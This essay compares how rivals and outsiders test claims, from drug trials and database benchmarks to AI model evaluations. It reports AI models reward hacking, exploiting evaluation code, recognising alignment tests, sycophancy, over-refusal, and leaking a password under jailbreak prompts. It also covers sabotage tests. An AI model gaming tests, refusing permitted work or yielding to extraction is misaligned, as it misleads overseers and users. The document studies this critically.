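In *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*, Pan, Chen and Zhang (2022) produced a million samples in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. IBM had only proposed a simulation, a nearly exact one, whereas they ran theirs and aimed only to match the accuracy of Google's very noisy chip. They also released their samples and code, and estimated that a top supercomputer could ideally finish in a few dozen seconds, faster than Sycamore itself. Google has since moved to larger circuits, for which critics have to start again. But for the original task, the time needed on conventional computers fell from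 a claimed 10,000 years to less than a day in about two years, without Google's cooperation and without anybody having to trust IBM.

### When every company wins its own trial

Even when rivals have nearly full access to a product, the public may learn little from their tests. Drug companies regularly run head-to-head trials, in which patients receive either the company's drug or a competitor's. They don't need the competitor's help because its drug is on the market.

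In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotics, which doctors prescribe for schizophrenia, with each other. About 90% of the trials sponsored by a drug company favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them.

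This pattern can arise even when companies report every number accurately. Suppose that two drugs each help 60% of patients at their best dose and 45% at half that dose. A company that tests its own drug at the best dose against its competitor's at half will find a 15-point advantage, which would be statistically significant with 200 patients on each drug. The competitor can find the same advantage for its own drug by reversing the doses. A company can also make the other drug's side effects look worse by giving too high a dose or raising the dose too quickly.

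The company also chooses the comparator. If its drug controls symptoms well but causes weight gain, it can pick a comparator that controls symptoms poorly. It can also choose the patients, for instance by enrolling people who have already done badly on the competitor's drug. A company may just be good at predicting which trials it will win, and running those isn't dishonest, but this can't explain why the winner between the same two drugs changes when the sponsor does.

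The result of a trial can also depend on its endpoint, the outcome used to compare the drugs. *Efficacy and safety of atypical antipsychotic drugs (quetiapine, risperidone, aripiprazole and paliperidone)* summarises a Cochrane review, a systematic review of the available trials, that compared risperidone with olanzapine. In two short trials with a total of 548 patients, the drugs did equally well on symptom improvement. In one 12-month trial with 279 patients, people on risperidone were about twice as likely to relapse or return to hospital as people on olanzapine. A company selling olanzapine would therefore prefer to measure relapse, while its competitor might prefer to measure weight gain, a well-known problem with olanzapine.

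The more outcomes a trial measures, the more chances its sponsor has of finding one that favours its drug. If two drugs are equally good and a trial measures five unrelated outcomes, the sponsor's drug will lead on at least one about 97% of the time. Most of these leads would be too small to be statistically significant, so this trick alone is weak, but it can supply a favourable sentence for the abstract. Heres and colleagues list doses, patient selection, statistical methods and the wording of results among the sources of bias.

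Selective publication could produce a similar figure. If companies won 30 of 60 trials and published all the wins but only three of the losses, 91% of the published trials would favour the sponsor. Readers can't tell from the published trials alone how much of the 90% comes from trial design and how much from selective publication.

In either case, a drug's win in its maker's trial is poor evidence that it is the better of the two, because it would probably have won even if it were worse. The 90% is an average over many pairs of drugs, so some individual trials were surely more informative than that average suggests.

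After years of competition between antipsychotics, Johnsen, Kroken and colleagues (2010), in *Effectiveness of second-generation antipsychotics*, still found no clear recommendation about which one a patient with psychosis should try first. In their own trial, they randomised 213 consecutive patients arriving at an emergency ward to one of four drugs and followed them for up to two years. They measured several outcomes, including symptoms, side effects, how long patients kept taking the drug and how soon they returned to hospital. This design took some choices away from the people running the trial, so a drug could not win merely because someone had picked a weak comparator or a single favourable outcome.

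### Licences that forbid publishing the result

Database companies found a way to let rivals and customers test a product while keeping the results private. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, measured the speed of several database systems, and Oracle's did badly. DeWitt told eWeek that Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, called DeWitt's department head and demanded that the university fire him, but the university refused.

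Oracle then added a term to its licence, which became known as the DeWitt clause, that prohibits users from publishing benchmarks of its databases without its approval. Most other database vendors copied it, according to Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021), although DeWitt told eWeek that IBM had not. Some cloud services have similar terms. In *DeWitt Clause*, a post on a Google Cloud forum, a user interprets Google's terms as allowing customers to benchmark its Spanner database but requiring written consent to disclose the results.

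The clause lets critics use the product but not publish their results. Databricks, itself a database vendor, says this is a major reason so many published benchmarks compare anonymous systems. A buyer who reads that "System B" is twice as slow as "System A" can't tell which product to avoid. Some people also don't bother to run a test whose results they can't publish, as Lukanin points out in *DeWitt Clause or Can You Benchmark a Database*, a post for the software company Cube. No one seems to have counted these skipped tests, and the people describing them mostly work for companies that compete with Oracle or want to appear more open than Oracle.

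The antipsychotic trials suggest the best defence of the clause. A vendor can reasonably fear that a competitor will tune its own database carefully, leave the vendor's on default settings, and publish the difference. But the clause also applies to a professor with no product to sell, and it lets the vendor approve flattering benchmarks and block publication of the others, even when it didn't commission the work.

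Competitors have sometimes countered licences that forbid benchmarking. Small Datum (2020), a blog about databases, quotes a term in Amazon's cloud contract that lets Amazon publish benchmarks of its customers' products even if their licences forbid it. A company that uses Amazon's cloud thus gives up some of the protection of its own licence. The blogger, who says he is not a lawyer, wonders whether the term lets Amazon respond to competitors that benchmark its products but forbid benchmarks of their own.

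In 2021 a dispute between two vendors led both to loosen their rules. Databricks announced a record on TPC-DS, a standard public benchmark, and claimed to be 2.7 times faster than its rival Snowflake and 12 times better value. Snowflake published different results for the same benchmark and said the two offered comparable value. Databricks then dropped its DeWitt clause, and Snowflake made a similar change, as Lukanin recounts. Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that PlanetScale, another vendor, also used to have such a clause.

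### Rivalry without a common test

The conditions for useful criticism held to very different degrees in these disputes:

| Dispute | Could critics reach the evidence? | Could they publish? | Who set the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BICEP2 | Not the dust data, until the teams pooled their maps | Yes | Both teams together, in the end |
| Google and IBM | Yes, the task was public | Yes | Google, in public and before anyone replied |
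| Antipsychotic trials | Yes for the drugs, less so for competitors' trial records | Yes | Each sponsor, for its own trial |
| Databases under a DeWitt clause | Yes, for anyone with a licence | Only with the vendor's consent | Whoever ran the benchmark |

Critics could draw firmer conclusions when they had access to the evidence. Without Planck's maps, Flauger and colleagues could only say that BICEP2's claim was unproven. Once the maps were available, the BICEP2 and Planck teams could identify what most of the signal was. In the Google case, the evidence was open from the start, and critics improved on one another's work for years.

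The drug companies had access, skill, money, a strong motive and the freedom to publish, but their trials still contradicted one another because they lacked a shared standard for a fair comparison. Their case shows an important limit of Milgrom and Roberts' argument, in which the opposed parties hold verifiable facts about the same thing, such as the apples in one box. A sponsored trial produces verifiable facts about a test that the sponsor designed, so two such trials can both be accurate and still leave a doctor not knowing which drug to prescribe.

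A reader can sometimes correct for this bias. Suppose drug A's maker finds A ahead of drug B by six points, and B's maker finds B ahead by two. If each trial favors its sponsor's drug by the same amount, the bias is four points and A is really ahead by two. But this works only if both companies publish, measure the same outcome, and run equally biased trials. If B's maker is better at designing flattering trials, A's real lead is more than two points, perhaps much more. More rivals would give the reader more trials, but no way to learn how biased each one is.

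The disputes that ended well had a test that neither side could adjust to suit itself. Google had committed to its task before IBM replied, and both companies could agree on whether a simulation was faster. The BICEP2 and Planck teams analysed the same maps together and published the result jointly. A standard benchmark doesn't guarantee such a test, as Databricks and Snowflake found, because whoever runs it decides how to configure the other company's product. They would probably have got closer to an answer if each had set up its own system and someone else had timed both.

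## What can outsiders check without the developer's help?

Anyone who can pay for a released AI model can rerun a public benchmark on it or look for a transcript in which it does something the developer says it never does. If the developer has published code or data to support a claim, outsiders can examine those directly, and what the developer keeps secret about the model hardly matters. The developer's terms of service may forbid some of these checks.

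### Honest testers, different numbers

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives several examples of how much the harness and the budget can change a score. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute had models attack simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of that range. An academic who can afford only the smaller budget will measure lower performance than the company did, even if both report their results accurately.

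The gap between scores from different harnesses can be much larger. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with the harness it uses for every company's models. On the same day it scored Astra at 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long session. The foundation considers the lower score the fair one for comparing companies, but the higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do with OpenAI's tools. An outsider who ran only the standard test would therefore be wrong to accuse OpenAI of exaggerating based on that result.

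Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model can complete it half the time. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not regard the figures as robust.

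OpenAI recommends that testers state what kind of claim they are testing. It says that to find out what a model can do at its best, they should use the strongest harness and budget that a capable user would, and that to compare two models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. This seems right and would prevent many pointless arguments. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding tool, which will tend to raise their scores. On a test of dangerous abilities, though, a higher score makes a model look more dangerous.

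### What defeats a check from outside

Training on the test questions is harder to detect, because an outsider who reruns the test will get the same result as the developer. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a random 30%. It will score 58% (the 30% it memorised plus 40% of the remaining 70%), whoever runs the test. A critic can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops, but the developer can reply that the new questions are harder. Keeping the questions private prevents most of this, but it also stops outsiders from rerunning the test.

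Members of the public can test GPT-5.5's answers but can't read its hidden reasoning, which can show whether the model recognised a test. Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when led to expect that a high score might block its release. According to OpenAI, the model answered almost every question correctly. But Apollo could also read the reasoning behind each answer, and it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weaker evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo this kind of access since GPT-5.

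Outsiders also can't test a model version that the developer hasn't released. According to GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), Meta admitted in April 2025 that it had promoted benchmark scores for a different version of a model from the one it gave developers. Outsiders can find the mismatch only if the company, or someone else with access to both versions, tells them which one was tested.

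### Terms of service and the safe-harbour proposal

A test can be technically easy but still break the developer's rules. Developers commonly forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, but a researcher testing whether they work has to try to bypass them. In the company's monitoring software, this researcher looks like someone asking for help with a weapon, so the company may suspend the account.

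*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect people who do safety research in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly from being sued by the developer. A technical safe harbour would protect the same people from losing their accounts. To identify real researchers, companies could let universities or non-profits vouch for applicants, or offer a transparent appeal to anyone they suspended. Some developers already ran access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute because the company chooses who gets in.

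Criminals may claim to be researchers, but vouching partly addresses this risk. The legal promise also gives criminals little, because it leaves the safeguards on and covers only people who behaved responsibly. It seems a small concession for a company that believes its own safety claims.

Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour for outsiders who test AI models, but it has not become a general rule. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this research from the law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the obstacles came mostly from the platforms' control over access, which an exemption would not have removed. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe-harbour commitment for AI research that companies can adopt for their systems. Adoption is voluntary,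 so a researcher's protection still seems to depend on whose model they are testing.

### Two claims that collapsed within days

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that wrote CUDA kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on Nvidia's chips. The company said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard programming library (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). It also published kernels for others to inspect.

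Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that people on X ran Sakana's kernels and one measured a threefold slowdown. Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 401* that another look at the code showed Sakana's system had found a way to exploit the memory used by the evaluation code, so that in a number of cases nothing checked whether the kernel's answer was correct. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a cheat of this general kind, in which the kernel does no calculation and the evaluation code looks for its output in memory the evaluation has already used. If the correct answer is still in that memory, the kernel passes, and it runs very fast because it calculates nothing.

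Lucas Beyer, who worked at OpenAI, also posted that the original code was wrong in a subtle way. Sakana conceded almost at once. In a statement reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company thanked the readers who had tested its kernels, apologised for its oversight, and said it had strengthened the evaluation code and was revising its paper and results. Outsiders didn't need to see the models behind the system to find the problem. Sakana doesn't seem to have lied. Its own test was too weak, and outsiders with a copy of the code could discover that faster than the company had.

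The second claim was about mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades.

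Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). His site lists a problem as "open" if he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves it (The Decoder). GPT-5 had found solutions in papers that Bloom said he had been unaware of (Slashdot, *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*, 2025). Weil deleted his post.

The evidence here was old, published mathematics, and the person who had listed the problems as "open" was best able to explain what the word meant. Sellke had accurately described them as "listed as open", but the claim became false when Weil changed this to "unsolved". GPT-5 had still done a useful literature search. Later models have produced their own proofs, some of which a computer can check line by line.

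### o3 and the missing fifteen points

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that wrote the problems, tested the released model and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

Outsiders could not check either number because nearly all of the questions are private. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them. This looks bad, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. The 50 withheld questions allow a partial check, since a model scoring far lower on them than on the rest would suggest memorisation. With only 50 questions,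 though, a model whose true rate is 25% will often score anywhere from about 13% to 37%, so only a large difference would stand out.

GizmoTechGuru quotes several innocent explanations that Epoch itself suggested for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or let the model compute for longer on each problem. OpenAI also used a set of 180 problems from November 2024, while Epoch used 290 from February 2025. The change of problems probably wasn't the main reason. OpenAI's score of 25% means 45 problems solved, whereas Epoch's 10% means only 29. If most of the old problems were still in the new set, the released model must have failed on many that the earlier system had solved. Luck is even less likely to explain the gap, because with this many problems 15 points is about four times the typical random error.

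The best explanation is that the two scores come from different systems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public o3 was "a different model" tuned for chat and product use, according to Business Ghana. It added that every version on sale used less computation than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for speed and ordinary use. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

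So OpenAI's 25% may well have been true of a system that customers could never buy. Epoch's test refuted what most people took the claim to mean, but nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the original measurement. Newer models soon passed o3, and in September 2026 Epoch declared even the benchmark's hardest tier saturated, meaning the best models solve nearly all of it.

### Picking the best of many tries

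LMArena runs a website, formerly called Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. Companies advertise a high place on the resulting leaderboard.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), several of whose authors worked at the AI company Cohere, argued that LMArena's ranking favoured a few large firms, which could test several unreleased models privately and publish the score of only one. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied, and Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to win about 64% of votes instead of 50%. The researchers also submitted several variants of their own to the real site and found that even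 a few brought sizeable gains.

LMArena replied that its policy on private testing had been public since 2024 and that any company could submit more models. It disputed the simulation and saw no sense in publishing scores for models that nobody could use, but it accepted a suggestion to change how it chooses which models visitors see.

Part of this disagreement is about how much the variants differ. On average, the best of ten draws from a bell curve lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points. That is a lot if the variants are nearly identical and each has collected thousands of votes. If the variants really differ that much, a company that releases the best one is releasing a better model, and its score is not misleading. The gain would be mostly luck if they are nearly identical, but it should also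 be smaller, and new votes after the release would gradually erase it.

Even after LMArena's answer, readers don't know how many private tests each company ran, because the published policy permits the tests but doesn't report how many took place. Outside researchers could estimate the number, but only LMArena and the companies had the full records.

### Google's chip layouts

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) claimed in *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* that an AI system at Google could plan the layout of a computer chip in under six hours, a task that normally takes engineers months. The layouts were reportedly at least as good as the engineers' in every important respect, such as power use and area. Google's evidence came largely from its own AI chips, whose designs are secret.

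Google released code for the method in early 2022 but not those designs. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the missing parts and tested the method on chip designs available to other researchers. They found that it generally did worse than simulated annealing, a much older technique that makes random changes and applies a gradually stricter test for keeping them. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, told readers in a September 2023 note that it was investigating.

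Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had not tested Google's method. The system is supposed to learn from earlier chips before starting on a new one, and Cheng and colleagues had skipped that step. Google's researchers said the critics had also used much less computing power and stopped the training too early. By then *Nature* had finished its investigation without retracting Google's original paper and had published an addendum by its authors. Critics continued to object, including Igor Markov, who worked for Synopsys, a company that sells chip-design software.

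The critics skipped the step that most needed Google's private data, which was learning from dozens of confidential chip designs. If that step is what makes the method work, outsiders could not test it fairly until somebody released a trained system, which Google did only in 2024. Google also points out that it has used the layouts in several generations of its own chips. That is real evidence that the method is useful, but it doesn't show that simulated annealing with the same computing budget would have done worse. More than three years after publication, the two sides still disagreed about what a fair comparison would be.

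### Who found the enzyme?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had discovered an unfamiliar enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). About 950 copies of Claude had spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One system, from viruses that infect bacteria, combined a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Nobody yet knows what the new system does, and no experiment has shown that it edits genes.

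A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had not published the work, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about it with Claude. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on the drafts. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them.

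Outsiders can check some claims in Anthropic's announcement better than others. They can check that the repeats exist, because the DNA is public. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that a 2021 journal paper published the genome of one virus that has them. That paper identified the enzyme but did not describe the repeats or the partner gene. Mestre doesn't dispute that the repeats exist.

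Whether Claude was the first to notice the repeats depends partly on what "first" means. Mestre says his team knew about them more than a year earlier. Anthropic says it knows of no earlier published work on the system, which is compatible with his account. Reporters reviewed messages, figures and other material documenting his research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told them that he and others had talked with Mestre about these systems for years. It therefore seems likely that people had studied the system before Claude found it, but it is less clear who first saw the repeats. Mestre can prove his team's claim by publishing dated records.

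The claim that Claude worked by itself is much harder to test. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) says that session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. The Irish Times notes that the scientists gave the agents five example enzymes but did not describe their exact prompts. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work, and that he thought undisclosed human guidance was the more plausible explanation. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, noted in the same report that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Their expertise could have shaped the instructions without any dishonesty, and the full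 prompts would show how much it did.

In one experiment, Anthropic gave seven of its models the DNA and asked them to describe the system. Infobae reports that when the sequence was pasted into the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats at least 90% of the time. When they received the same data as files, along with analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%, often because it never read a long enough stretch of DNA to see more than one repeat. The experiment makes it more believable that Claude spotted the pattern unaided. But spotting repeats in a sequence that someone has already selected is easier than choosing that sequence from thousands, and a model that had learned about the system from Mestre's drafts would also pass. A stricter test would repeat the search with a model that Anthropic finished training before Mestre first described the repeats to Claude.

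Coincidence is also plausible. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes, which it had found with a model trained only on DNA. Anthropic's authors posted their paper on a public server on 11 October, but Recul noted five days later that outsiders still couldn't compare the two sets of evidence.

### Do disputes settle faster when the evidence is public?

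In the table below, a dispute counts as settled when the developer concedes or neither side still contests the main facts.

| Claim | Critic | Was the deciding evidence public? | Time to settlement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's kernels run 10 to 100 times faster (February 2025) | Users on X | Yes, the code | Days | Sakana apologised and revised its results |
| GPT-5 solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (October 2025) | Thomas Bloom | Yes, the older papers | Days | OpenAI's vice-president deleted the claim |
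| o3 scores about 25% on FrontierMath (December 2024) | Epoch AI | No, neither the questions nor the version tested | About four months | The released model scored about 10%; outsiders never repeated the first test |
| LMArena's ranking treats companies fairly (disputed from April 2025) | Authors of *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Partly, without the full records of private tests | Not settled | LMArena changed how it selects models but rejected the main charge |
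| Google's AI lays out chips as well as engineers do (June 2021) | Academics and chip-design specialists | Partly, the code but not Google's chips | Not settled after three years | *Nature* kept the paper; critics still objected |
| Claude discovered an enzyme system with little human direction (September 2026) | Mario Rodríguez Mestre | Partly, the DNA but not the prompts or Mestre's drafts | Not settled by mid-October 2026 | Both sides held evidence that outsiders had not seen |

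Of the six disputes, only the two with fully public evidence ended within days. If openness had nothing to do with speed, there would be a 1 in 15 chance that the two open disputes were also the two quickest. This suggests a link, but the calculation assumes a fair sample, and these cases are famous because somebody objected loudly, so they aren't one. A false claim that nobody could check would not appear in the table, so the table probably understates the harm of secrecy. Many claims that outsiders checked and found to be true are missing too, because a successful replication rarely makes news. The enzyme dispute was only weeks old in mid-October and may yet end quickly.

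The disputes that were settled quickly were also easy to check. Running a kernel takes minutes, and Bloom knew what he had meant on his own website. Google's quantum-computing task was also public from the start, but critics still needed about two years to find a good enough algorithm for ordinary computers. Public evidence seems to make a quick settlement possible without guaranteeing it, and the effort required for the decisive check then determines how long the dispute lasts.

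The chip-layout dispute suggests that partial openness can prolong an argument. Critics had enough of Google's code to run a serious test, but Google could truthfully reply that their test left out something important. If Google had released nothing, critics could have said only that its claim was unproven. They could have tested the method Google was defending if it had released the trained system in 2021.

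## Do competing developers test one another's claims?

AI developers run their competitors' models all the time, mostly in private. Crouse reported in *Claude API Controversy* (2025) that when OpenAI had to explain in August 2025 why it was using Anthropic's model Claude, a spokesperson said it was for industry-standard benchmarking and safety work. The public mostly sees such comparisons in launch announcements, where the company's new model usually comes out ahead. They deserve limited trust because the company benefits from a favorable result. More usefully, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's models for safety faults in the summer of 2025 and published the results.

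### The exchange of summer 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in June and early July and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale. Each company used the other's public API, which lets programmers send requests to a model, and each relaxed some of the external safety filters that would have blocked the tests. The results therefore describe the models rather than ChatGPT or the Claude app, which might have stopped some of the bad answers.

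*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's side of a joint exercise with OpenAI. Anthropic started from 250 seed prompts, each a short description of a situation to explore. A version of Claude Opus 4 that rarely refuses requests played the user and invented the surroundings, such as a company's files. In one conversation it posed as a partner at a wealth-management firm, and GPT-4.1 recommended risky, high-fee investments for a retired widow of 68 who wanted a steady income. The ordinary Claude Opus 4 scored each conversation for faults such as flattery or help with crime, and Anthropic's researchers read some of the conversations themselves. The reported scores are averages over roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

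On most of these tests, o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. Bowman and colleagues rank o4-mini with o3 in their summary, but their main text groups it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse than Claude on many measures, including misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests when their instructions encouraged it, and a simple request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 had many of the same faults but resisted misuse more. Every model except o3 showed some degree of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, a model came to encourage a user who seemed delusional, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. But o3 was the most likely to refuse harmless requests, doing so in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

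OpenAI (2025) mostly used tests it already ran on its own models. In one, it hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. In another, Claude did best at following the operator's instructions when users pushed against them. Human testers had found the prompts for that test by attacking particular OpenAI models, so Claude may have weak spots that these prompts missed.

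OpenAI also asked each model 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, and the disguise that worked best on it was asking about the past ("how did people…"). In tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved least, while Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than off. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, Apollo Research created the 13 scenarios in these tests, so OpenAI was partly relying on an outsider's idea of scheming.

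The best-known result in OpenAI's report is that Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a factual test that didn't let models look anything up. When it did answer, it was still often wrong. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements.

Which behaviour is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right answer does. In an invented example, a cautious model answers 30 of 100 questions, 10 correctly and 20 incorrectly, while a bold one answers 95, 35 correctly and 60 incorrectly. The bold model gives 25 more right answers and 40 more wrong ones, so the cautious model is better if a wrong answer does more than 25/40, or about 63%, as much harm as a right answer does good. OpenAI pointed out that refusals limit Claude's usefulness. Anthropic could as easily have pointed out o3's false statements, and both would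 have been accurate descriptions of the same results.

### Weak points in the tests

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | Long simulated conversations led by Claude | Prompts and scenarios, mostly from OpenAI's existing tests |
| Who graded | Claude, with some human reading | Automated graders, with some human reading |
| Could the tester read the other company's reasoning text? | No | Yes, at least in part |
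| Claude's reasoning mode | Off in the main tests | On in most tests |

Anthropic used a Claude model to judge Claude against its competitors, which creates an obvious risk of bias. It hid each model's name from the judge, except where a model identified itself in its answer. This prevents simple favouritism, but the judge may still prefer the kind of answer Claude gives. OpenAI's tests show how much a grader can distort a comparison. Its grader reliably recognised blunt refusals but sometimes wrongly failed models that steered the user towards something harmless, and it made this mistake more often with Claude. After reading the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap between Claude and o3 on the disguised questions came from the grader.

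Even a small bias of this kind can change a ranking. If two models each resist 95% of attacks, but the grader wrongly fails 2% of one model's good answers and 8% of the other's, they score about 93% and 87%. Bowman and colleagues trusted their automated scores most for serious misuse. They called the absolute values meaningless because they depend on which situations the seed prompts happened to cover.

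Anthropic had also built its tools for Claude. In most of its tests, OpenAI's models had to write their commands as plain text instead of using OpenAI's own method, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all conversations. Such errors can make a model look safe, for example by preventing it from sending an email that would have leaked information. In a separate test of secret sabotage, which used OpenAI's method, Claude succeeded far more often than OpenAI's models. Anthropic attributed most of that difference to its set-up, which discarded the models' reasoning between turns. It thought the tool errors had little effect on its findings about misuse and sycophancy, which is plausible because those findings depend mainly on what the model writes.

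Anthropic could not read o3's private reasoning, so it had little way of knowing whether o3 had recognised a test. OpenAI could read at least some of Claude's reasoning and published passages in which Claude Opus 4 noticed that someone was trying to trick it. In one, Claude revealed a password after explaining that it would not.

The companies showed each other their results before publishing, to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings. This is a sensible precaution when each side is using an unfamiliar model, but it also let each company object while it still held unpublished findings about the other. Neither report seems lenient, though outsiders can't compare the drafts with the final versions.

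Anthropic's favorable finding about o3 is more credible than its findings about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because Anthropic had nothing to gain by praising a competitor's model. But the finding depended on the test, since o3 no longer did better than Claude when Anthropic let a different Claude model choose its own lines of attack, with 50 runs against each model.

The biggest limitation is that the exchange covered only released models, so it could not have stopped a dangerous release. Anthropic noted that the models' time in public use had already made major surprises unlikely. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.1, and both companies said the new models had improved on the faults the exchange found. OpenAI also said that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, so the public may have learned more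 from the exchange than the companies did.

### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude between the tests and the reports. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, which quotes WIRED's original story, dates the revocation to a Tuesday, apparently 29 July 2025. Anthropic's spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, in direct violation of Anthropic's terms. Those terms bar customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service", train competing models, or reverse engineer the service.

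According to Briefly's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its own internal tools before Anthropic revoked its access. OpenAI called the decision disappointing, given that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic told WIRED that it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

Benchmarking is hard to separate from product development. If OpenAI measures how well Claude writes code and finds that GPT-5 does worse on some kind of task, it has run a fair benchmark and also learned what to fix. The published accounts don't show how much of OpenAI's use went beyond measurement. Anthropic may well have been right that OpenAI broke its terms, but it wrote the terms, decided whether OpenAI had complied, and imposed the penalty. A competitor that depends on access to a rival's model therefore has a reason to be careful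 about what it publishes.

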